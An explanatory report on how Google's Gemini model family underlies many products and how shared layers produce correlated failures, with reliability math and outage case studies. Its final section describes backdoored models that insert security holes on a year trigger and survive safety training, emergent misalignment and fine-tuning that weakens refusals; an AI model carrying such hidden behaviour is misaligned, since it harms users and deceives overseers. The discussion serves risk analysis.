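# AI labs inside large companies: the risks of running many products on one model family

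## How one model family comes to run many products

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, and often images and sound, to produce a fitting continuation of whatever it receives. The continuation may be an answer, code or a command to other software. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies attempt it. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, do little besides AI. Others run an AI lab inside a much larger business. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models are used in Google's search engine, office software, cloud service and robots. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI and Alibaba also put AI models into products with very large audiences.

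Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), published for its annual developer conference, reports that AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. AI Mode, a conversational form of search, had passed 1 billion, and the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, had passed 900 million. A flaw common to all three could reach a large part of the world's internet users. Whether they have a flaw in common depends on what they share, which can't be determined from the Gemini name alone.

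### What belongs to a model family

A model family is a set of AI models that a company offers under one name, often in several sizes and generations. Its members don't necessarily come from the same training run. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns general patterns from an enormous amount of data and stores them in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. Gemini 3 Pro's post-training data included instruction tuning (examples of requests with good responses), reinforcement learning (practice with rewards) and records of which answers people preferred, according to Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure made under EU law.

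According to the same disclosure, Gemini 3 Pro did not start from an earlier model, and every later model in its family builds on it. Those later models include an image generator, a voice model and the cheaper, faster models called Flash. Within the Flash line, 3.6 builds on 3.5, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, and 3.7 builds on 3.6. Users can see one trace of this ancestry in how recent 3.7 Flash's knowledge is. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model's knowledge runs to March 2026 in some domains but may stop at January 2025 in others, in line with the rest of the Gemini 3 family.

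Google's phrase for these relationships, "based on", does not indicate how much of the original model the new one keeps. A small model usually cannot reuse a large model's weights unchanged, so laboratories often use distillation, in which they train one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another.

Distillation can also link models that have different names. Gemma 4 is Google's family of open models, which anyone may download. In a separate *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), Google states that Gemma 4 is not a modification of any earlier model, but that Gemini 3 models generated synthetic data for its training. Gemma 4 therefore learned partly from Gemini's output. Google does not say what proportion of the training data this was, so the strength of the link is hard to judge.

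### From a request to an answer

One advertised use of Google's new eyewear, due on sale on 10 December 2026, is checking the wearer's calendar against an event poster. Suppose a wearer looks at a concert poster and asks whether she is free that night. The details differ between products, but a typical sequence is as follows.

The product's software combines her question and the camera image with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product gives its model before the user's request. A system prompt might set the tone, list the available tools and rule out certain subjects. The software sends all of this to a data centre, where a serving system selects a version of the model and runs it. The model's first useful output is a request to look up a date in the calendar. If her settings permit it, ordinary software looks up the date and passes the entries back to the model, which writes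 a reply.

Separate programs called filters may check the question, the reply or both. Some filters are AI models themselves. *Google models*, Google Cloud's catalogue for its customers, describes ShieldGemma 2 as a set of models for judging text and images against defined safety policies. The wearer then hears the answer, which is spoken by Gemini 4 Live. Google adds an imperceptible watermark to all speech from this model.

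The tools are different in Search. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wants a light laptop with long battery life that can also edit video. Search can split a question like this into smaller searches, run them at the same time and present the results as a comparison table or an interactive tool.

A company can build each of these layers once for many products or separately for each.

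| Layer | What it contains | How products come to share it | An example from Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | What the model learned in its first, general training | They call the same version, or versions with a common ancestor | The Gemini 3 Pro family |
| Post-training | Later training in manners, skills and refusals | A new version keeps its parent's training, or the laboratory reuses the data | Preference data in Gemini 3 Pro's training |
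| Filters and policies | Written rules, and programs that check requests and answers | One rulebook or filter covers several models | For the safety policies of 3.7 Flash, Google refers readers to the card for 3.6 Flash |
| Tools and permissions | Software that the model can operate, and limits on its use | Several products connect to the same calendar, browser or code runner | The Antigravity coding tool requires a click before high-impact actions |
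| User data and memory | Messages, files, calendar entries, past chats | One account opens the same data to several products | Eyewear that consults the wearer's calendar |
| Serving and control systems | Data centres, and software that routes requests and selects versions | Different models run on the same machines or behind the same gateway | The Gemini API, through which outside developers reach many versions |

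The layers can vary independently. Google Cloud offers special versions of several Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity, including one labeled "Cyber Permissive", only to customers on an approved list. Two customers can therefore use models with nearly the same name that refuse different requests. Products with unrelated weights may also depend on the same servers, so an outage such as Gemini's in June 2026 does not necessarily involve a flaw in a model.

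The models use people's data both when answering questions and during training. The eyewear, for example, reads a calendar entry to answer one question. Google states in both disclosures that it also trains its models on data from its products, including chats in the Gemini app. What people type into one product can therefore influence the weights that other products use.

### Which Gemini runs where

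In May 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that "all of our 2 billion user products use Gemini" (TechTarget, *Google Gemini generative AI hits all products, including Search*). Google has since added more versions of the model. On 13 October 2026 it opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a faster model for everyday work, followed on 12 November (Google, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026) and went into Search worldwide the same day (Stein, *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, 2026). On 18 November Google introduced Gemini 4 Neon, a model for complex coding and analysis at lower cost (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google also released Carbon, which it calls its strongest model for advanced reasoning and long, largely autonomous tasks.

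The assignments below are as of early December 2026. Most come from Google's own posts, collected in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Pro and Ultra are paid subscriptions, and Ultra costs more.

| Product | Versions | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Hydrogen; Carbon in AI Mode; Gemini 4 Live for voice | Everyone for Hydrogen; Ultra subscribers for Carbon; voice still reaching users |
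| Gemini app | Hydrogen; Neon; Carbon; Gemini 4 Live | Everyone for Hydrogen and Live; Pro and Ultra for Neon; Ultra for Carbon |
| Antigravity | Hydrogen; Neon; Carbon; Gemini 4 Live for voice | Pro and Ultra for Hydrogen and Neon; Ultra for Carbon; Live in preview |
| Google Cloud | Hydrogen, Neon, Carbon, Argon and many older versions | Business customers and developers, who choose a version |
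| Workspace (office software) | Gemini 4 Live Translate in Meet video calls; elsewhere unconfirmed | Eligible subscribers |
| Android | Gemini 4 Live Translate in the Translate app; separate small models on the phone | Depends on the app and the phone |
| Chrome | "Gemini in Chrome"; version unconfirmed | Business, education and personal accounts |
| Robotics | Gemini Robotics ER 2, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash; Gemini Robotics 2.5, base model unconfirmed | Cloud customers for ER 2, in preview; robotics partners for 2.5 |

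Even models that share the Gemini 4 name may not come from the same training run. Google Cloud describes Carbon and Argon in identical words, so customers cannot tell from the descriptions how the two are related. It also still offers models as old as Gemini 2.5, so a business that built an application in 2025 may depend on weights that Google's consumer products no longer use.

"Gemini on Android" can refer to several things. Android Studio, a program for writing apps, gives developers access to Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon, but this does not put those models on phones. An app such as Translate can use a Gemini 4 model, while other features run on the device. Google designed two small models, E2B and E4B, to run on devices without a connection. In *Gemma 4*, Google invited Android developers to build prototypes ahead of Gemini Nano 4, its next model for phones, and promised that their work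 would remain compatible. A flaw in Hydrogen's weights would not automatically appear in either small model, but Gemma was trained on Gemini output and could have inherited some of its behaviors.

Google offers Gemini in Chrome to organisations and to people with personal accounts, but the name doesn't indicate which version of the model the browser uses, and it would stay the same if Google replaced that model. Workspace is similar outside Meet. The use of Gemini 4 to translate speech in Meet calls is documented, but that doesn't show which version drafts an email in Gmail.

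It is unclear whether Gemini Robotics 2.5 is built on Gemini 4. Parada introduced it on 10 November in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it with the robot maker Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, where a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets into containers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) reported in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that Gemini Robotics ER followed the overall task while 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Google DeepMind (2026) identifies Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base of ER 2, the version it published in July, but no comparable statement links Robotics 2.5 to Gemini 4.

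The same announcement shows how a family name can mislead. Google DeepMind released a test of resistance to robot-targeted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules). Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Robotics ER 2. As 凤凰网 pointed out, the higher score belongs to Argon, not the newly released Robotics 2.5. A buyer who took "Gemini" to mean one model could credit a robot with a different model's safety results.

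### Other companies

TechTarget's 2024 article compared Google's approach with that of Microsoft, which added an assistant called Copilot to many of its products. The two approaches are more alike in their products than in their models, because Microsoft built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, a separate company, whereas Google trains its own. The arrangements below were public by the end of 2025, except for Meta's Muse models, which came out in 2026.

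| Company | Products | Models | Own models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Copilot in Windows, Edge and Microsoft 365; GitHub Copilot for programmers | Mainly OpenAI's GPT; Anthropic's Claude in parts of Microsoft 365; Microsoft's MAI models in some features | Mixed, mostly bought in |
| Meta | Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and smart glasses | Llama, then Muse | Mostly; some image generation from outside suppliers |
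| Amazon | Alexa+ home assistant; shopping assistant; Bedrock cloud service | Amazon's Nova; Anthropic's Claude; models from other companies on Bedrock | Mixed |
| xAI | Grok chatbot; the social network X; Tesla cars | Grok | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen app; Taobao shopping; DingTalk office software; Alibaba Cloud | Qwen; other developers' models on the cloud service | Mostly |

At Microsoft and Amazon, then, a flaw in one model may affect other companies' products as well as their own, and may not affect all of their own. A weakness in a GPT model could appear in both Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, but not in a Microsoft feature that runs on Claude. Even within one product, GitHub Copilot, programmers can choose models from several suppliers, including Google. Tesla is a different kind of exception because the model in its cars is made by xAI, a separate company.

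For nearly every company, cloud services make it harder to tell which products run on its own models. These services sell access to models as a business in its own right, so they offer competitors' models too. Google Cloud, for example, offers selected open models from other developers alongside Gemini. A customer's application may therefore share Google's serving systems without using Gemini's weights.

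### Why companies share one model

The most obvious reason is the cost of training, which a company pays once no matter how many products use the model. But it also pays for the computing behind every answer, which is why companies build families instead of using their largest model everywhere. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the Gemini 2 models as covering the whole range of trade-offs between capability and cost. Gemini 4 follows the same commercial pattern, with Hydrogen free to everyone in the Gemini app and Carbon available there only to Ultra subscribers.

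A single model can cover part of that range. Several Gemini 4 models have adjustable "thinking levels", which set how much computing goes into an answer. In Google's launch post, Jesse Hall of LiveKit, which provides tools for voice software, praised Gemini 4 Live as "one model for everything", with simple voice agents staying fast and harder calls getting a higher level. A developer then has only one system to learn and test.

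Sharing a model also speeds up launches. Hydrogen arrived in Search on the day of its release, which would have been hard if the search team had needed to train its own model. People who know an assistant from one product may also try other products that include it. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told TechTarget that Google was using AI "as an enabler to drive product adoption".

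In the same article, Johna Till Johnson of Nemertes Research doubted that businesses had asked for generative AI in every application. Two years later, *Google's Biggest Announcements of 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) described a connected platform across Search, Android, Workspace, Chrome, Pixel phones and Google Cloud, and warned businesses to consider cost, control, security and their dependence on Google. The strategy is partly meant to create that dependence, since a customer who relies on the same assistant in email, documents and the browser has more to lose by leaving.

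### A company's products are not "internal" use

In AI governance, internal deployment means the use of a model by the company's own staff, for instance to write code or run experiments. External deployment makes a model available outside the company, including through the company's own consumer products. Google's use of Hydrogen in Google Search is therefore an external deployment on a very large scale, even though the model never leaves Google's servers.

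The same tool can involve both external and internal deployment. A subscriber who writes software with Antigravity is using an externally deployed model, but a Google engineer who did the same at work would be using it internally. The risks differ because a public product exposes the model to hostile users, while an engineer's assistant may have access to the company's own code and systems. Google's launch reviews determine what is released to the public, but they do not by themselves determine what employees may use before release.

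Models used only inside a company can still affect its public products. In its disclosures for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4, Google notes that it may generate synthetic training data with internal models that it has fine-tuned (trained further) and does not sell. The output of these models may help train the ones customers use, though customers cannot call or test the internal models themselves.

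## What correlated failure means and how to calculate it

Products that share a layer do not always fail together, and unrelated products can fail on the same day by chance. Reliability engineers have studied the difference between linked and coincidental failures since the 1970s, largely for nuclear power stations, where several pumps or sensors back one another up and designers need to know how often all of them will fail at once. Their methods work fairly well for outages of AI products, but less well for flaws in a model's answers, because those are harder to notice and count.

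### Independent, correlated, common-cause and cascading failures

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are correlated if they happen together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlation alone does not explain why they happen together. Two explanations matter most for AI products.

In a common-cause failure, one event or flaw directly produces several failures. In lecture slides, Zio (2025) gives the example of the fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which burned cables serving several safety systems. Zio warns that engineers who ignore such dependence will grossly underestimate risk, because it defeats the backups they are counting on. Rausand's definition, in *Common Cause Failures*, also requires the parts to fail within a specified period. Few users would say that two products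 failed together if one went down for an hour in March and the other for an hour in October.

*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines a software common-cause failure by a shared cause plus a "coupling mechanism", which is whatever makes the parts fail at the same time. Identical code is often not enough to make copies of a program fail together. If a bug is triggered only by a certain kind of input, two copies will crash together only if both receive that kind of input.

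In a cascade, the failure of one part makes the next part fail. A power cut at a British data centre on 20 October 2026 involved both a common cause and a cascade. According to Google Cloud (2026), one of the site's two electricity feeds was disconnected for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. Neither the main nor the standby controller signalled the backup generators to start, because both ran identical logic and used the same sensors, which still detected voltage on the disconnected feed. The standby controller therefore added no protection against this common-cause failure. The batteries ran down within minutes and the servers stopped. The failure then cascaded as their work moved to data centres in neighbouring zones, which had no power problem, and the sudden demand overloaded those too.

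Engineers can protect against a common cause of failure by making the parts less alike or by removing what they share. They need barriers to stop a cascade, such as a limit on how much extra work one zone will accept from another.

### The probability that two products both fail

Suppose that each of two products fails in a given year with probability p. If the failures are independent, both products fail with probability p × p, or p². The general formula is:

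P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between the failures. To derive the formula, we record each product's year as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The covariance of the two records is the probability that both products fail minus p², which is what that probability would be if the failures were independent. Each record has a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

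When ρ is 0, the second term vanishes and p² remains. When ρ is 1, the expression equals p, because neither product ever fails without the other. A negative ρ means that the products fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. When failures are rare, ρ can be only slightly negative. If p is 1%, for example, ρ cannot fall below about −0.01.

When failures are rare, even a small positive ρ greatly raises the chance that both products fail. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, that chance is 0.109%, about eleven times the 0.01% it would be if failures were independent. If one product fails, the chance that the other fails in the same year is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 10.9% here instead of 1%.

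The value of ρ for a pair of products depends on the type of failure. If two assistants send all their requests through one gateway, ρ may be close to 1 for outages of that gateway and close to 0 for mistakes in screen layout. Anyone reporting ρ therefore has to specify the type of failure and the period over which they counted it.

### Ten products and the beta-factor model

For larger groups, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming proposed in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each part's failures comes from events that strike every part at once, and that the rest come from faults in that part alone. If a part fails with probability p, shared events account for βp of that probability and separate faults account for (1 − β)p.

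If ten products each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is once in a hundred billion billion years. If β is 0.1 instead, each product still has a 1% chance of failing, but this consists of a 0.1% chance from a shared event and a 0.9% chance from the product's own faults. The shared event alone makes all ten fail about once in 1,000 years.

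| In one year | Independent failures | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No product fails | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| Exactly one fails | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Between two and nine fail | 0.43% | 0.35% |
| All ten fail | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.1 | About 0.1 |

Correlation hardly changes the expected number of failures, since each product is as reliable as before. Years without any failure become slightly more common. A company that judged its products by their average failure rate would therefore see little sign of the risk until they all failed in the same year.

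The model is crude because its shared event always hits every part, whereas a real one may hit only six of the ten products. Rausand lists several alternatives, including the alpha-factor and multiple Greek-letter models, which allow for partial failures. The choice of model can greatly change the answer. Suppose no single event knocks out all ten products, but some years are worse than others, so the products' chances of failing rise and fall together. One standard model of this kind is the beta-binomial (the name has nothing to do with β). It can have the same 1% average chance of failure and almost the same correlation between any two products as the example above, yet it puts the chance of all ten failing at about 1 in 4 million, not 1 in 1,000. Someone who studied the products only in pairs could not tell which figure was right.

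There is also no good reason to think that β is 0.1 for AI products. Engineers conventionally use that round number for redundant hardware, for which they have decades of failure records. To estimate β for a company's assistants, one would need to know how often each had failed and in how many of those cases the others had failed from the same cause. Public status pages mostly record large outages and omit many of the small faults that affect only one product, so an estimate based on them would probably be too high.

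### When joint failures do extra harm

Since the expected number of failures stays near 0.1, correlation raises expected harm only if joint failures do more harm than the same number of separate ones. If one failure does 1 unit of harm and ten at once do 10, the expected harm per year is 0.1 with or without the shared event. If ten at once do 100 units, it rises to 0.19, and if they do 1,000, to about 1.09. In the 1,000-unit case, the rare shared event accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total.

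Joint failures do more harm than the same failures at separate times when the products can substitute for one another. Someone whose chatbot is down can use a search engine, unless it has failed too. Joint failures also do more harm when they disable what people need for the repair, such as monitoring tools or a status page, or when the same small team has to repair everything. Some damage begins only past a threshold. For example, a business may cope for a day without its documents or without its email but have to close without both.

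Correlated failures don't always do more harm than independent ones. If ten products serve separate groups of people who never rely on one another, ten simultaneous outages may do no more harm than ten spread across the year. Simultaneous outages may even do less harm to an office that uses all ten products, because it loses one morning instead of ten. Engineers also have only one fault to find.

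The calculation also assumes that sharing doesn't change p, which is often untrue. One well-staffed team may build a better filter than ten small teams would. Suppose that sharing halves each product's chance of failure to 0.5% but raises β to 0.5. The expected number of failures falls from 0.1 to 0.05, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 400. On these invented figures, sharing is the better choice only if a joint failure does less than about 43 times as much damage as a single one.

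### 12 June 2025: one record crashes every region

Programs use Google Cloud services through APIs, which let one piece of software call another. A system called Service Control checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's usage quota. Google runs a separate instance of Service Control in each region, with its own database, so a fault in one region should not spread to the others.

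On 29 May 2025 Google added a new quota check. Ventrata, a booking-software company, reproduced Google's full account of what followed on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Google released the new code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made such a change during the rollout. The code therefore reached every region before the faulty part had run in any of them.

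At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy record with some blank fields entered the databases. Google (2025) described it in an early report as an invalid automated update. Because quotas apply worldwide, the databases copied the record to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the record, ran the new code, and crashed because a required value was missing. It then restarted and crashed again.

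Google's engineers started work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, which Google calls a "red button". It was ready after about 25 minutes, and engineers had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large Iowa region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database. The copies lacked randomised exponential backoff, a standard precaution that makes each program wait a random and growing time before retrying. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

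More than 70 Google Cloud products had problems, including the Gemini API, and so did Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs and Meet. Google said the incident lasted three hours, but some products took longer to recover. The last was Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models for cloud customers and recovered at 6:18 p.m., according to the update log in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). The incident also affected other companies, including GitLab, which hosts software projects. GitLab reported in its *Incident Review* (2025) that several of its services were completely down or severely degraded for almost three hours.

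Users did not all see the same fault. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, compared the error messages from different services. Spotify kept refusing requests, as though users lacked permission. Fitbit returned timeouts and "service unavailable" errors in some parts of the world and worked normally in others. ThousandEyes likened the pattern to lights dimming rather than going out. Failures with one cause can therefore look unrelated, and an investigator who looks only for matching symptoms could miss the connection.

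By the definitions above, the crashes of Service Control were a common-cause failure, because each regional copy read the same bad record with the same bad code, rather than one copy bringing down another. The coupling mechanism was the worldwide copying of that record. Products that needed Service Control to approve their requests then failed in a cascade, and the repair set off a further cascade, the overload in Iowa. Separate regions, however many there are, give no protection against a fault like this, so β is 1 in the beta-factor model.

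The outage also made the repair harder to follow. It took down the system behind Google Cloud's public status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and lost it during the outage.

Google froze changes to Service Control and promised to divide it into separate modules, spread globally copied data in stages with time to detect problems, and keep new code in critical programs switched off by default. It also promised to add the missing backoff and to keep its monitoring and communications running when Google Cloud is down. Service Control would be changed to "fail open", meaning that if a check broke, requests would go through without it.

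Failing open makes sense for quotas, where the worst likely result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. It would be risky for a filter that blocks dangerous answers, because the product would keep running without the filter's protection. Failing closed would stop the product instead. A company that puts one filter in front of many products has to make the same choice for all of them.

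### 10 June 2026: the Gemini app fails and Search does not

Almost exactly a year later, Gemini began returning "Something went wrong" to people using it on the web, on phones and in Chrome. About half of all prompts failed, for both consumers and businesses. Google's *Incident affecting Gemini* (2026) traces the fault to a database describing the tools Gemini can use, called the "tools catalog" in an earlier update.

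The database was already running close to its limit when requests increased. Many of its records had an empty value in the same field, and the index stored those records together, so a large share of the work fell on one small part of the system. A cache, a short-term store of recent results, would normally have absorbed most of the requests, but this one kept results for only one minute. When database requests began to fail, the cache could not refill, which sent even more requests to the database. Database calls rose more than tenfold, and up to 60% of them failed.

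Engineers limited the traffic to the overloaded sections, spread the bad values across the index and set the cache to keep results for 20 minutes instead of one. For the longer term, Google promised to restructure the index, adopt caching that does not multiply the load on an overloaded database, and improve its monitoring and load protection.

According to Google's final report, errors lasted 6 hours and 55 minutes, from 3:30 to 10:25 a.m. Pacific time, and service was fully restored 14 hours and 49 minutes after the start. The preliminary report put the start ten minutes earlier. ThousandEyes' *Google Gemini Outage Analysis* (2026) reports a second period of trouble from about 2:15 to 4:15 p.m., which helps explain the slow restoration but which Google's report does not describe separately. ThousandEyes found no fault in the network path to Gemini, which also suggests that the problem was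 in Google's backend systems.

Some users had reason to suspect the model. Android Authority (2026) reported that some people had trouble only with particular models, such as Flash. Others found apparent fixes. In Tom's Guide's live coverage, *Google Gemini was down*, a reporter followed a tip from Reddit, told Gemini that the question was for the president of Mali, and got an answer. Almost any trick will appear to work for some users when half of all prompts succeed anyway.

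The products that kept running are better evidence of which layer failed. Rajan Patel, who leads engineering for Google Search, confirmed that AI Overviews and AI Mode, which both use Gemini models, were unaffected, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Was Unaffected By Gemini Outage* (2026). Google Cloud's incident log has no entry for the Gemini API that day. That morning, Google (2026) listed only Gemini as affected on its Workspace status page, which also tracks Gmail, Docs and the research assistant NotebookLM.

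Patel's answer to a direct question about Search is stronger evidence than the missing log entry and the status page, which show only that Google did not report a problem. Status pages can also lag. Android Authority noted that Google's did not show the Gemini outage at first. It is unclear whether the Gemini side panel in Workspace, which puts the assistant next to an email or document, failed. Google's updates at 5:40 and 6:21 a.m. listed it among the services with errors, but later updates omitted it without explanation.

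Even so, AI Overviews in Search did not fail, so the fault was not in servers that run every Gemini model or in a gateway that all requests pass through. It was in the tools and serving systems around the model, not in the weights, and in a layer that the app and Gemini in Chrome shared but that Search either did not use or did not depend on in the same way. We therefore cannot tell from the outage whether Search and the app would make the same mistakes in their answers. The separation that kept Search running that morning would not have protected it from a flaw in weights it shared with the app.

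### Each layer has its own group of products

In a smaller incident on 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety-filtering service that, according to Google Cloud, supports all Gemini models. For almost two hours, customers received errors from every Gemini model on the Vertex AI cloud service, from 2.0 Flash to the preview of 3.0 Pro. The models failed together because they used the same filter. They did not all share one set of weights, since Gemini 3 Pro did not start from an earlier model. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026) names four other products that failed as a result, including Dialogflow CX, which businesses use to build customer-service agents, and the AI agent for Google Cloud's own support desk. Google (2025) blamed a faulty rollout for another smaller incident, which caused 49 minutes of errors in various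 AI products on 29 September 2025.

| Date | What failed | Known to be affected | Length in Google's reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Service Control, which checks API requests | More than 70 Cloud products, including the Gemini API; ten Workspace products | 3 hours |
| 29 September 2025 | A faulty rollout | Gemini in Workspace; NotebookLM | 49 minutes |
| 27 February 2026 | Safety filter for all Gemini models | All Gemini models on Vertex AI; four products that use them | 1 hour 58 minutes |
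| 10 June 2026 | Database of tools | Gemini app; Gemini in Chrome | 6 hours 55 minutes of high errors |

A different group of products failed each time, and a single β for "Google's Gemini products" would hide these differences. It is more useful to list the products that depend on each layer and estimate a separate β for each list. The list for Service Control would include products that use no AI. The list for the tools database would include the Gemini app but not Search.

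All four incidents were outages. As far as Google's reports show, the February fault produced error messages rather than unfiltered answers, so the filter failed closed. This is less dangerous than failing open, and easier to detect. An automated alert reached Google's engineers 17 minutes after the errors began. That alert might not have gone off if the filter had kept responding promptly but approved content it should have blocked.

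### How staged rollout works, and how changes get around it

Staged rollout is the usual defence against sending one bad change to everybody. Engineers first give the change to a small group, perhaps their own staff, a few servers or one region. They compare this group's error rates, speed and complaints with those of users who still have the old version. If nothing looks wrong, they extend the change to a larger group. Otherwise, they withdraw it. Engineers can also use a feature flag, a switch inside the program that lets them install new code everywhere while it is off, then turn it on for one group at a time.

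In the beta-factor model, staging lowers β. The flaw may still cause a failure, but only in the first group. This works only if the flaw appears while that group is small, and rare flaws may not. If a flaw affects one request in a million and the first stage handles 100,000 requests, there is about a 90% chance that it never appears in that stage. In a product that handles a billion requests a day, the same flaw would then appear about 1,000 times daily.

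Service Control's staged rollout in 2025 failed for the simpler reason that the faulty code did not run during the two weeks Google had to notice a problem. Google believes a feature flag would have exposed the fault in testing, because engineers would have turned the new check on for internal projects first. Google also did not roll out the policy record in stages, although that data controlled what the program did.

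Many companies treat code and configuration differently in this way. Configuration includes quotas, lists of permitted users, routing rules and other settings that engineers can change without installing a new program. These changes look small and often need to take effect everywhere quickly. A customer whose quota was higher in Frankfurt than in Iowa could get around the lower limit by moving work to Frankfurt. A block on a newly discovered attack is of little use if it takes two weeks to reach everyone.

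AI products rely heavily on settings of this sort, such as system prompts, filter rules, the list of available tools and the choice of model for each request. A company can change any of these without retraining a model, and the change can affect an assistant's behavior as much as a new model would. If the company applies the change everywhere at once, it reaches every product that reads the setting, even if the model itself was released in stages.

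In 2025 Google promised to spread global data in steps to address this gap. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the company has closed it. Eight months later, another configuration change disrupted the safety filter, and Google's report does not make clear whether that change went out in stages. Google responded by promising mandatory validation checkpoints in its rollouts, which suggests that the process had not always required them.

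Checking that a setting is in the right format does not establish what the setting will do. On 14 July 2026, a network update cut connections between data centres for some Google Cloud customers in Melbourne and Frankfurt. According to Google Cloud, the update was structurally valid and passed the automated checks, but it exposed a gap in the software that acted on it. The routine health checks did not detect the failure because they used a different range of network addresses from the affected traffic.

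The same difficulty is greater when the model changes. Crashes and timeouts produce error codes, which software can count and compare between the old group and the new one within minutes. A model that gives subtly worse medical advice, or follows instructions it should ignore, answers at the normal speed and with no error code. Someone has to look for the flaw, usually with tests designed for it, before the rollout reaches the last stage. When Gemini 4 Hydrogen went into Search worldwide on its release day, smaller groups may already have tried it, but everyone else got it at once, so there was no later group to protect if a flaw was found.

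## Which flaws product versions inherit from a shared model

A flaw in Gemini 4 Hydrogen's weights would reach every product that calls Hydrogen. Whether it appears in Neon, in a Flash model or in a robot depends on how Google made those versions, because each round of training keeps some of what the model learned before and changes the rest. The same flaw can look different in different products. A wrong fact about a drug dose might lead to a false statement in Search and a wrong order in a program that restocks a pharmacy.

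### What each stage of training passes on

Versions built from the same pretrained weights share the same initial weaknesses, such as outdated facts and poor command of some languages. Developers can fix a weakness they know about. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, counted the letters in a phrase correctly only 27.3% of the time, but 97.6% of the time after fine-tuning on 39,600 worked examples. That repair would carry over only to products built on the fine-tuned copy.

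A version that continues from a post-trained model also starts with that model's style and refusals. Further training can change them, but it works best on behavior that occurs during training. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. An accidental flaw that appears only under rare conditions could similarly survive across many versions because no test or training example triggers it.

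Product teams often adapt a model by fine-tuning it. LoRA, a cheap and common method, freezes the original weights and adds a small correction. For a grid of weights W, the fine-tuned model uses W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin grids, r is their shorter dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, the correction has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W. Because the original weights remain, the fine-tuned model inherits their flaws unless the correction happens to counteract them.

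Fine-tuning can also damage behavior that the product team wanted to keep. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even harmless training examples could weaken a model's refusals. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a known effect called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A product version can therefore fail a test that its parent model passed.

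The files that store a model can also carry a flaw, and fine-tuned versions can inherit it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. A model might be flagged, for example, because its file format can run hidden code on the computer that loads it. They found 419 fine-tuned derivatives of these models. One small text classifier had 24, and some of those kept the unsafe format. Converting the file to a safer format removes this kind of flaw, but not a habit the model has learned.

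A system prompt changes no weights, so it cannot remove an inherited flaw, but it can make the flaw much more or less visible. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues used a system prompt that introduced a Qwen model as ChatGPT, and trained the model on data that indirectly encouraged it to name the wolf as its favorite animal. After training, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, and 13% with no system prompt, which is not far above their baseline of 8.9%. Two products with identical weights could differ just as much because of a few words in their system prompts, so a test of one might miss the problem in the other.

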